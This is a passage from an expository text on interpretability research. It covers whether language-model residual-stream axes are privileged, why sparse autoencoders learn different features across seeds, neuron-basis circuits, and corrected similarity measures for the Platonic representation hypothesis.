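A large coordinate may have no meaning and no counterpart in another model. To find out whether the axes recur across models or have meaning, de Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test from the last section to the residual streams of 12 language models from six families: GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and Mamba, which has no attention layers and instead keeps a running summary of the text. They compared each model's axes with those of other models, with brain activity and with linguistic features.

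The comparison between models used 627 English sentences and 12 pairs of models. Each pair contained the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and either one of the other 11 models or a copy of Pythia trained from a different random start. The average correlation between matched axes was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and the correlation was higher in the native basis for all 12 pairs. The two Pythia copies matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it did for the other pairs. The preference for the native axes therefore does not depend on two models having the same architecture.

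Most of the match remains after rotation, probably because the models share a few strong directions of variation. The score of 0.27 thus mainly reflects a shared geometry, and only the 0.02 that rotation removes is evidence about the axes.

The brain recordings came from people reading the same sentences in a scanner, eight in the first experiment and six in the second, with some taking part in both. De Varda and colleagues matched each voxel in the brain's language network to a single axis of each model. Randomly rotating the axes lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in the first experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the second, and the correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments. The correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. These figures use the most reliable voxels, but even their responses in two sessions correlated at only about 0.09 in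 the first experiment and 0.13 in the second.

The linguistic features covered word forms, grammar and meaning. One test used invented words with a correct or incorrect ending, and another used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. A third tested category membership, contrasting "caterpillars, and other insects" with "caterpillars, and other gems". The last two used people's ratings, one of how strongly a word relates to each of six senses and the other of how pleasant, exciting and controllable the thing it names feels.

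| Feature | Native score minus random score | Models with a higher native score | Score of the best shared rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

Among the 12 grammatical phenomena, the effect seemed larger for agreement and irregular forms, which show up in the form of a word, than for purely structural rules. It was statistically significant for eight of them.

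### What "partially canonical" means

For each target, the best rotation de Varda and colleagues found scored higher than the native axes in all 12 models, on data not used in the search. They call the axes partially canonical because the native basis scores higher than a random one but lower than the best one.

For the brain, the native axes score about a third of the way from random to best. With all the language voxels included, the random, native and best scores were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. For the other models and the linguistic features, the native score is much closer to random than to best.

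However, a high score for a linguistic feature mainly shows that some direction in the stream encodes it, because a rotation can turn one axis towards whichever direction predicts the feature best. De Varda and colleagues also tried a single rotation for all their feature tests, and it did almost as well as a separate rotation for each. But the tests contain only 23 quantities to predict, and the models have hundreds of axes or more. Fitting 23 directions is much easier than finding one basis for everything a language model encodes, which may be impossible if the model encodes more features than it has axes.

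### Sparser readouts and the effect of training

Information is also easier to read from a few coordinates in the native basis. In the toy fruit network, we can read redness from one native axis, but after the rotation we need 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. De Varda and colleagues put all the units on the same scale, so that outlier coordinates would not distort the results. They then fitted a weighted sum of the units to each linguistic feature and measured how concentrated the weights were in a few units. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the native basis than after random rotation. This concentration might reduce interference, because changing one feature would disturb fewer of the units that encode others, but they did not test this.

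To see when the preference for the native axes appears, they used 29 training checkpoints from Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they compared two models of the same size that had started from different random weights. Before training, the native axes matched better than rotated ones by an average of 0.003, which was not distinguishable from zero. By the end, the difference was 0.014. It grew most later in training, after about 60 billion tokens, and was still growing at the last checkpoint.

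Training thus creates most of the effect, but it does not steadily make the models' individual axes more alike. In all but the smallest model size, the match in the native basis peaked within the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps, then dropped and only partly recovered. In the two largest sizes, a rotation-invariant measure of similarity rose throughout training, so two models can become more alike in their geometry while their individual axes match less well.

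Adam could explain why a model treats its axes differently from other directions, but it does not by itself explain why separately trained models put similar information on them. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the stream inherits its axes from the feed-forward layers, where a nonlinearity does act on each unit. Adam scales each weight that connects these units to the stream separately. If a coordinate of the stream receives most of its input from a few units, it will respond to much the same things as they do, and contravariance theory gives a reason to expect those units to recur across models. De Varda and colleagues have not yet tested this. One test would be to repeat the comparison on models trained with and without Adam, which could start with the checkpoints that Park and colleagues have released.

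### How far to trust the result

The study's matching rule ignores the sign of a correlation, so an axis that falls whenever its target rises counts as a match. When de Varda and colleagues counted only positive correlations, all their conclusions held except that the effect in the second brain experiment became marginal. They attribute the change to the largest GPT-2 model. In its later layers, every unit varies in the same direction along one dominant pattern, so a native axis can match only voxels that rise with this pattern, while a rotated axis can vary in either direction along it. This puts the native basis at a disadvantage that has little to do with what its axes encode.

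They also left out the first token of each sentence, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special symbol. In most of the models, these tokens had vectors orders of magnitude longer than the rest. Including them inflated the results, and a few huge values could have produced much of the agreement. The findings therefore describe how models encode ordinary words and do not explain the most extreme activations.

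At each of four depths, the average difference was positive for all eight targets, and it was significant in 28 of the 32 combinations, so the effect does not come from one favourable layer. All 12 model pairs agree, but this is weaker evidence than 12 independent pairs would give, because every pair includes the same Pythia model and uses the same sentences, and four of the models are versions of GPT-2. Repeating the comparison with other reference models would make the test stronger.

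The models have between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. The effect grew during training, which might suggest that larger models trained for longer would show more of it. Greater size might also change how features share the available axes, and newer training methods might weaken or remove the preference.

### Units and directions

The average gain of 0.021 between models could come from a slight improvement in every match, or from an improvement of 0.42 in 5% of them and none in the rest. In the second case, only a few coordinates would be well worth studying one by one.

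Either way, the result justifies studying single coordinates of the stream, as long as researchers compare each with random directions. A coordinate's response to plural nouns means little if a random direction would respond almost as strongly. A coordinate can be privileged even if it responds to several unrelated properties, because it can still carry more information about one of them than a random direction would.

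Researchers who want to find or change a particular feature will usually do better with directions, because the best direction predicts each tested feature much better than any single native axis does. De Varda and colleagues reach the same conclusion but warn that methods based only on distances and angles miss whatever the axes add. Their results concern the residual stream. In the feed-forward layers, the nonlinearity privileges the axes, so the case for studying single units there does not depend on the small effect found in the residual stream.

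The study gives a little support to the strong reading of the natural abstraction hypothesis, on which systems converge on the same axes as well as the same information. That support would be even weaker if the shared axes depended on the Adam optimizer, because they would then partly reflect the choice of training algorithm. The weak reading does not require shared axes, because a model's axes can change while every category and every distance between inputs stays the same.

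### Why vision might differ

De Varda and colleagues suggest that the native axes of language models fall further short of the best rotation than those of image networks because language puts more demands on each unit. The same stream has to carry word forms, grammar, meaning and the topic of the conversation. Giving each its own axis would limit interference but use up the available axes, so a model may end up with a compromise. They cite evidence that the same regions of the human language network also handle both word meanings and grammar, which would make representations of language more mixed than those of vision.

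The vision and language models in this comparison differ in the kind of layer studied as well as in subject matter. The convolutional networks in the vision studies apply a nonlinearity to each unit, while the residual stream does not. Kapoor and co-workers found no privileged axes in vision transformers, which suggests that architecture accounts for at least part of the difference. A fairer test would use the same matching rule to compare the residual streams of image and language transformers, and also their feed-forward units. If the language models still showed a weaker preference for their axes in both places, the explanation based on the many demands of language would be more convincing.

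## Whether sparse autoencoders find a unique set of features

Rotation replaces one set of axes with another of the same size, so if a model encodes more features than it has axes, no rotation can give every feature its own axis. Researchers who suspect that language models do this look for a larger set of directions, usually with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. It finds thousands of directions that people can interpret, but it doesn't find the same ones each time it is trained.

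### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two units stores three features as directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0)
f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The representation is x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃, where the feature strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃ are nonnegative. No choice of two axes isolates all three features. Perpendicular axes can line up with only one of the three directions. Slanted axes can line up with two, say f₁ and f₂, but f₃ = −f₁ − f₂, so f₃ has coordinate −1 on both.

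The network can still tell the features apart if few of them are active at once. To read a feature, it can take the dot product of x with that feature's direction and replace negative results with zero, as ReLU does. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the readings are 1, 0 and 0. But if all three are equally active, they cancel out and x is (0, 0), the same as when none is active. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean storing more features than dimensions.

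To describe such a layer, we need an overcomplete set of directions (one with more directions than dimensions), called a dictionary. Unlike a basis, a dictionary does not give each point a unique description. Strengths of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same x as strengths of 2, 1 and 0, because adding the same amount to all three does not change x. We therefore need a rule for choosing between descriptions, which is usually to prefer the one with the fewest active features.

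### Units that respond to unrelated things

Researchers began to suspect superposition because many units respond to several unrelated things, a property they call polysemanticity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from the image classifier ResNet50. One unit responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

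But a unit can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out. The features may be perpendicular but not line up with the units, as in the rotated fruit network, where rotating the axes back would separate them. The network may also represent features nonlinearly, or use a code that does not consist of separate features. A unit that responds to both lipstick and wild boars is therefore weak evidence that the layer has more feature directions than units.

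### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary from a large collection of another network's representations. It turns each representation x into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second the decoder. W_enc and W_dec are matrices of weights, b_enc and b_dec are constants, and σ is a function such as ReLU that makes many entries zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one SAE unit, and the matching column of W_dec is that unit's direction. Training minimises

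L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z),

where S(z) is a penalty on activity, often the sum of the entries of z. Some designs have no such penalty. A TopK autoencoder, for instance, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

The reconstruction error alone can't determine the directions. If we turn the three directions in the plane by 60 degrees, the new dictionary can also rebuild every point exactly. However, f₁ now lies midway between two of the new directions, so describing it takes two active units with a total activation of 2, instead of one unit with an activation of 1. If the features usually occur one at a time, the sparsity penalty favours the original directions. If they usually occur in equal pairs, it favours the turned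 ones, because f₁ + f₂ is itself one of the new directions. Sparsity therefore selects the most economical description of the data, which need not be the one that the network uses. (It can select anything at all only because the decoder must be linear, which rules out arbitrary recodings.)

A researcher has to choose the number of SAE units and either the strength of the sparsity penalty or k. The random seed also matters because it sets the starting weights. The loss has many local minima, and different starting weights can lead to different ones.

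### When sparsity guarantees an answer

Sparse coding theory gives conditions under which a point has only one sparse description. If any 2k directions in the dictionary are linearly independent, no point has two different descriptions that each use at most k directions. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero, which independence rules out. In the plane, any two of our three directions are independent but all three together are not, so this result covers only points with a single active feature.

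We also have to find the directions. If only one of the three features is ever active at a time, every data point lies on one of three lines through the origin. Any dictionary of three directions that describes each point with a single direction must have one along each line, so the dictionary is unique apart from the order, sign and length of its directions. Theorems extend this result to several features active at once, given the independence condition and enough examples of each combination of features.

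An SAE does not meet the assumptions of these theorems. It reconstructs its inputs only approximately, its training may stop at a poor local minimum, and nobody knows the true number of features. Its encoder is also too simple to always recover the correct strengths. In the plane, if the first two features are both active with strength 1, each has a dot product of only 0.5 with x. No other weights for a ReLU encoder would give the correct strengths for all three single features and all three pairs.

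In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover known features from artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and activated about 20 of them in each sample. Any 100 of these directions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so each sample has at most one description that uses 50 or fewer features. They also gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

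When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other popular designs explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. Since TopK found the features, the data contained enough information to identify them, and the other designs failed because of their own limitations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

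### Training again with another seed

Early results, such as those in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), suggested that training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this more thoroughly in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 units, on one feed-forward layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed.

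Paulo and Belrose then paired the units one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two directions). They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. By chance, the best match for a random direction among 32,000 others in this layer's 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15.

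Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer of a Pythia model, using different random seeds, and found that only 42% of the units were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 units trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. They also trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of the units in any one of the nine had no counterpart in the other eight. The way this share fell with each extra seed suggested that some units would remain unmatched however many SAEs they trained.

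Many of the unmatched units were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. This description scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automated test of how well it predicted when the unit was active. However, the unit's assigned partner in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. A convincing description therefore doesn't show that another training run would find the same feature.

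Overlap depends on how one trains the SAE. Longer training increased it, while adding units or allowing more of them to be active reduced it. ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on total activation were more consistent than TopK ones, although TopK did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Paulo and Belrose think design and size partly explain why more than 90% of features recurred in earlier studies of GPT-2. Shared starting weights can also inflate agreement. Another study matched features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose learned that all of those SAEs started from the same seed.

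Counting unmatched features treats them all as equally important. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied several models, layers and SAE designs and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the representations and predict the next word. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form.

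Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features can reflect a stable subspace, meaning that every run finds the same plane or other low-dimensional region but divides it differently. Suppose a network places some property evenly around a circle, as it might with the days of the week. Three SAE directions spaced 120 degrees apart describe the circle exactly as well as the same three turned by 60 degrees. The nearest directions in the two dictionaries have a similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count all six units as unmatched, even though both dictionaries cover the same plane. This case resembles the perfectly round colour space.

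### Larger dictionaries

Changing the number of SAE units also changes the features. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for text in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) that a larger SAE split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting would be fairly harmless if it only divided broad categories into narrower ones, because "dog" remains a category when we also recognise breeds.

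In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. To test completeness, they took units from a larger SAE and added them one at a time to a smaller SAE trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Some units improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed the information they carried. Others made it worse because they duplicated existing units, but these could replace the units they duplicated. Some of the duplicates resembled several units of the smaller SAE, which suggested that the larger SAE had combined features rather than split them.

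The sparsity penalty can favour a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that combines separate features into one unit. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six units can give each colour and each shape its own unit, so a blue square activates two units. An SAE with nine units can give each combination its own unit, so a blue square activates only one. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and both have strength 1, the total activation falls from 2 to about 1.41. The larger SAE is sparser even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

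Leask and colleagues tested whether units are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke down a unit for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The network may still have a separate feature for Einstein, since those parts would also describe Max Planck. The second SAE also has its own dictionary size and penalty, so there is no more reason to consider its parts atomic than the first SAE's units. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

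### Partly random autoencoders

Since nobody knows the true features of a real model, researchers judge SAEs by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE could pass these tests without learning its features properly. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on representations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In the first version, they froze the decoder directions at random values. In the second, they froze the encoder weights at random values instead. In the third, they let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at least 0.8.

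| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions predict a unit's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Because the gaps are small, these tests cannot establish that an SAE's directions are the model's own. The small gaps don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, because the partly random versions could also learn a lot. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn which texts should activate each unit, so a unit may be easy to describe even though its direction is arbitrary. In the third version, the directions themselves can be partly learned. A random starting direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, but a unit that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting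 direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to the feature.

### Matching features across models

A feature that appears in several independently trained models cannot be an accident of one SAE run or one network. We can find such features by giving two models the same text and matching SAE units whose activations rise and fall together. Comparing directions would not work, because the two models' axes need not correspond and may differ in number. Rotating one model and its SAE together would not affect the matches. Bricken and colleagues reported that SAEs trained on different small transformers learned mostly similar features, which resembled each other more than they resembled their own models' neurons.

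This seems to conflict with the low overlap between seeds, but the two tests have different standards. Two SAE units can respond to much the same text even when their directions differ by more than 45 degrees. The models may also have the same common features while their SAEs divide up the rare ones differently.

Methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid the matching step by training one dictionary on several models at once. For models A and B, the loss has the form

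L = ‖x_A − W_A z‖² + ‖x_B − W_B z‖² + λS(z).

Both models share the feature activations z, but each has its own decoder, W_A or W_B. If we rotate A's representation, we can rotate W_A to match without changing z, so the shared features do not depend on either model's axes.

However, the loss favors shared units, because one unit that serves both models incurs the sparsity penalty once, while two separate units incur it twice. The method may therefore merge features that differ slightly. Because both models process the same text, a shared unit may also track an obvious property of the text that neither model uses much. To show that the models share a feature, a researcher would have to change it in each model and check that their outputs change in similar ways.

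### The case for returning to neurons

Some researchers now argue that the neurons in feed-forward layers are a usable set of features. These neurons are the units inside the layer where the nonlinearity acts, not the coordinates of the residual stream. Language models have many more of these neurons than residual coordinates. Finding them doesn't require choosing a dictionary size, a penalty or a seed.

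*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons with SAE units as parts of circuits, the small groups of components that produce a particular behaviour. The researchers studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". If a circuit is good, the model keeps this preference when the researchers set every component outside the circuit to its average value, and loses it when they set the components inside the circuit to their average values instead.

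Earlier comparisons used the output of the feed-forward layer, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before this mixing and got circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons still did slightly worse than SAE units, but a better method of estimating each component's contribution closed the gap. A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of nearly 460,000 in the model, then passed both tests almost perfectly.

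The comparison undermines one reason for using SAEs, the belief that circuits made of neurons must be large. But a neuron can belong to a small circuit for one behaviour and serve other functions elsewhere, so testing whether neurons have a single meaning requires examining what they do across many kinds of text.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, made the stronger claim in an October 2026 essay that most neurons have one main meaning. One of his examples is a well-known neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, because it also responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. He proposes that neurons acquire related meanings step by step during training. For example, one language neuron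 responds first to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself".

In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. His preliminary figure for the newer Qwen3-32B is about 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

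The definition matters because random directions also seemed coherent in Szegedy and colleagues' early experiment. The 70% figure would be evidence that the neurons are special only if random directions, judged the same way, scored well below it.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million pieces of text, recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped neurons that often appeared together. They tested the groups on new text by removing a group, or by keeping it and removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers. For 10.3% of the new texts, some group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for random groups. The other texts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or groups that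 the method missed.

One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them made almost no difference, because the others could compensate, but removing all six greatly changed the predictions (a median KL divergence of 4.99). When Shilov and colleagues kept these six and four neurons that ranked among the most influential on more than 20% of texts, and removed the other 86,000 or so in the same six layers, the predictions hardly changed (0.053). The meaningful unit seems to be the group's combined effect, which may amount to a single direction that several neurons reinforce.

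Using neurons avoids the choices that come with an SAE, but not the randomness in training the model. Brown and colleagues found that the units of two image networks trained from different starting points matched only partly. For language models, Shilov and colleagues cite families of neurons that recur across independently trained copies of GPT-2, and de Varda and colleagues found a small preference for the native axes in the residual stream. Neither result shows that most neurons have a counterpart in another model.

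### Which instability counts against natural features

When two SAEs trained on the same network learn different features, whatever categories the network uses are still the same. The difference may come from poor training or from rare features that an SAE has too few examples to learn, and neither is a reason to doubt that the features are natural. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, most SAE designs failed to recover features that were known to be in the data.

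When sparse autoencoders find different directions and the representation gives no reason to choose between those directions, as with the circle, it is a mistake to call any one direction in the plane a natural feature. The plane itself may still be one. The gear's speed and temperature raised the same problem.

Composite units such as "blue square" reveal a flaw in the sparsity penalty, which favors them whether or not the network uses them. Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a unit such as "dog" into breeds, is harder to interpret. If larger dictionaries always produced the same breeds, they would support Wentworth's expectation that natural categories form a discrete set with several levels. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds agreed less as dictionaries grew, so the finer divisions may be partly arbitrary. But agreement could also fall because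 larger dictionaries contain more units for rare features, which SAEs recover badly, and the experiments do not separate these explanations.

Strong evidence against natural features would require finding a feature that recurs across seeds and affects one model's behavior, but has no counterpart, either as a direction or within a subspace, in other capable models trained on similar data. The search method would also need to have recovered known features from artificial data with the same mix of common and rare features. Otherwise, it might simply have missed the counterpart.

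## How far different models converge

Searching other models for a counterpart to each feature is slow, so most research on convergence compares whole representations at once. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known claim from this research, a conjecture that neural networks' representations converge towards a single statistical model of reality as the networks grow and improve. The name refers to the ideal reality that Plato placed behind appearances.

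### The hypothesis and its first evidence

Huh and colleagues treat pictures and text as different views of one world, so they expect a model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text to arrive at similar representations of that world. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the work began in early 2023, when researchers knew that larger networks trained on more data did better at many tasks but did not know why.

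In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues encoded 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with a vision model and the pictures' captions with a language model. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own in the language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. The trend was very weak on another measure, centred kernel alignment, so the original result depended on the choice of measure.

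Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, discuss one target that Huh and colleagues suggested models might converge on. It measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

K(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))].

Some training methods pull together the representations of things that occur together. Under ideal conditions, these methods make the inner product of the representations of x and y equal to K plus a constant, where K is the natural logarithm of how many times more often x and y occur together than chance predicts. If they occur together ten times as often, K is log 10, or about 2.3. These inner products determine every distance between representations, so two models that converged perfectly in this way could differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift, and their axes would still be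 arbitrary.

Bangachev and colleagues doubt that this explains the evidence. K may differ between training sets, and between pictures and text. A representation with a few thousand dimensions may also be too small to reproduce K for billions of items. The derivation covers certain contrastive methods, but its relevance to ordinary language models is less clear.

### What each measure ignores

Let X and Y be the tables of two models' representations, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted. Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is

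CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one model also have a large one in the other. If we rotate X to XQ, the numerator becomes ‖QᵀXᵀY‖², which equals ‖XᵀY‖², and the denominator does not change either.

The neighbour measure is the average over all inputs i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k, where N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the sets of k nearest neighbours of input i in the two models.

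| Measure | What it compares | Recodings it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | how well linear combinations of one model's units match those of the other | any invertible affine map |
| Linear CKA | inner products between inputs | rotation, shift, uniform scaling |
| Procrustes | the gap that remains after the best rotation | rotation and shift, plus uniform scaling if both tables are first put on one scale |
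| Mutual nearest neighbours | which inputs are close to which | anything that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours |

The fruit network shows how these differ. Doubling the redness axis moved the apple's nearest neighbour from the melon to the cherry. If we compare the fruit before and after this change, CKA is still 0.98, but the overlap between nearest neighbours falls to two thirds, because one of the three fruits has a new one. The canonical correlations are all 1. (With only three points in two dimensions they could hardly be anything else, which was Kornblith and colleagues' objection to measures that ignore every linear map.)

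All four measures are rotation-invariant, so they test for shared structure rather than shared axes, unlike the axis-sensitive matching in the image-network experiments. The common practice of clipping unusually large activations before looking for neighbours may break this invariance slightly. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) do this in *Back into Plato's Cave*, following Huh and colleagues. If the clipping acts on each coordinate separately, it depends on the axes and would affect the outlier coordinates of language models.

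### How unrelated models can look similar

A similarity score between two models means little unless we know what two unrelated models would score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this baseline can be far above zero and rises with model size.

Suppose X and Y are independent random tables with n inputs and d units, and that each varies equally in every direction. The expected value of ‖XᵀY‖² is then proportional to d², while that of ‖XᵀX‖² is proportional to d(n + d), with the same constant. Dividing one by the other gives

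CKA ≈ d / (n + d).

With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, two unrelated representations score about 0.5. With eight times as many units as inputs, the highest ratio in Gröger and colleagues' replication of the Wikipedia experiment, they would score about 0.89. Unrelated representations score this high because a few points in a space of many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so two such arrangements resemble each other whatever the points represent. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers these scores but does not remove the problem.

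CKA is also inflated for models whose representations are partly shared. If half of the variance in each representation came from a common source, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited data. With 1,000 inputs, the measured value is about 0.62 for models with 1,000 units, and it approaches 1 as the models get wider.

Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If one model's ten nearest neighbours of an input were chosen at random from the other 999 inputs, the expected overlap with the other model's ten would be 10/999, or about 0.01, regardless of how many units the models have.

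The number of layers also affects the score. Nobody knows which layers should correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. If the chance scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average for 144 pairs and about 3.5 for 2,304. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller, but deeper models are still more likely to get a high score by chance. Deeper models are usually also wider, so depth and width both raise the raw scores of large models.

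### What remains after the correction

Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to measure the baseline directly. They shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one, recompute the scores for all pairs of layers, and record the highest. They use the same shuffle for every layer, and repeat the procedure hundreds of times. Let τ be the level that only 5% of the scores exceed. The corrected score is then

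(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the real score s is below τ. For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a τ of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1.

A repeat of the Wikipedia experiment compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all. For each measure, it tested how closely the score followed the ranking of the language models by ability.

| Measure | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
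|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias formula | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trends in the global measures weaken greatly but remain above zero, at 0.45 and 0.39, and the Procrustes figure comes from a smaller set of 48 pairs. The trend in neighbour overlap hardly changes. All 204 pairs still score above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Vision and language models therefore share some global structure, but there is little evidence that they share more of it as they improve.

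Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on how near they are. To test this, they used a version of CKA that counts only inputs within a short distance of each other. After the correction, most pairs of models scored no better than chance. This test is weak, however. It measures the similarity of two inputs as exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is their distance and σ is a bandwidth. Inputs ten bandwidths apart have a similarity of e⁻⁵⁰, so with the smallest bandwidth there may have been almost nothing left to compare.

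### Relations and distances

The nearest-neighbour measure is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, while CKA is global and uses numerical values. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues could not tell which of these two differences mattered. It separates them with a global measure that ignores distances and with versions of both measures that take distances into account.

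Their global measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. With n inputs it has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. To bring in distances, You and colleagues give each shared neighbour or link a weight of

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / t),

where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. The constant t sets how strict the comparison is. If the two lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when t is 1, 0.39 when t is 0.1, and less than 0.0001 when t is 0.01.

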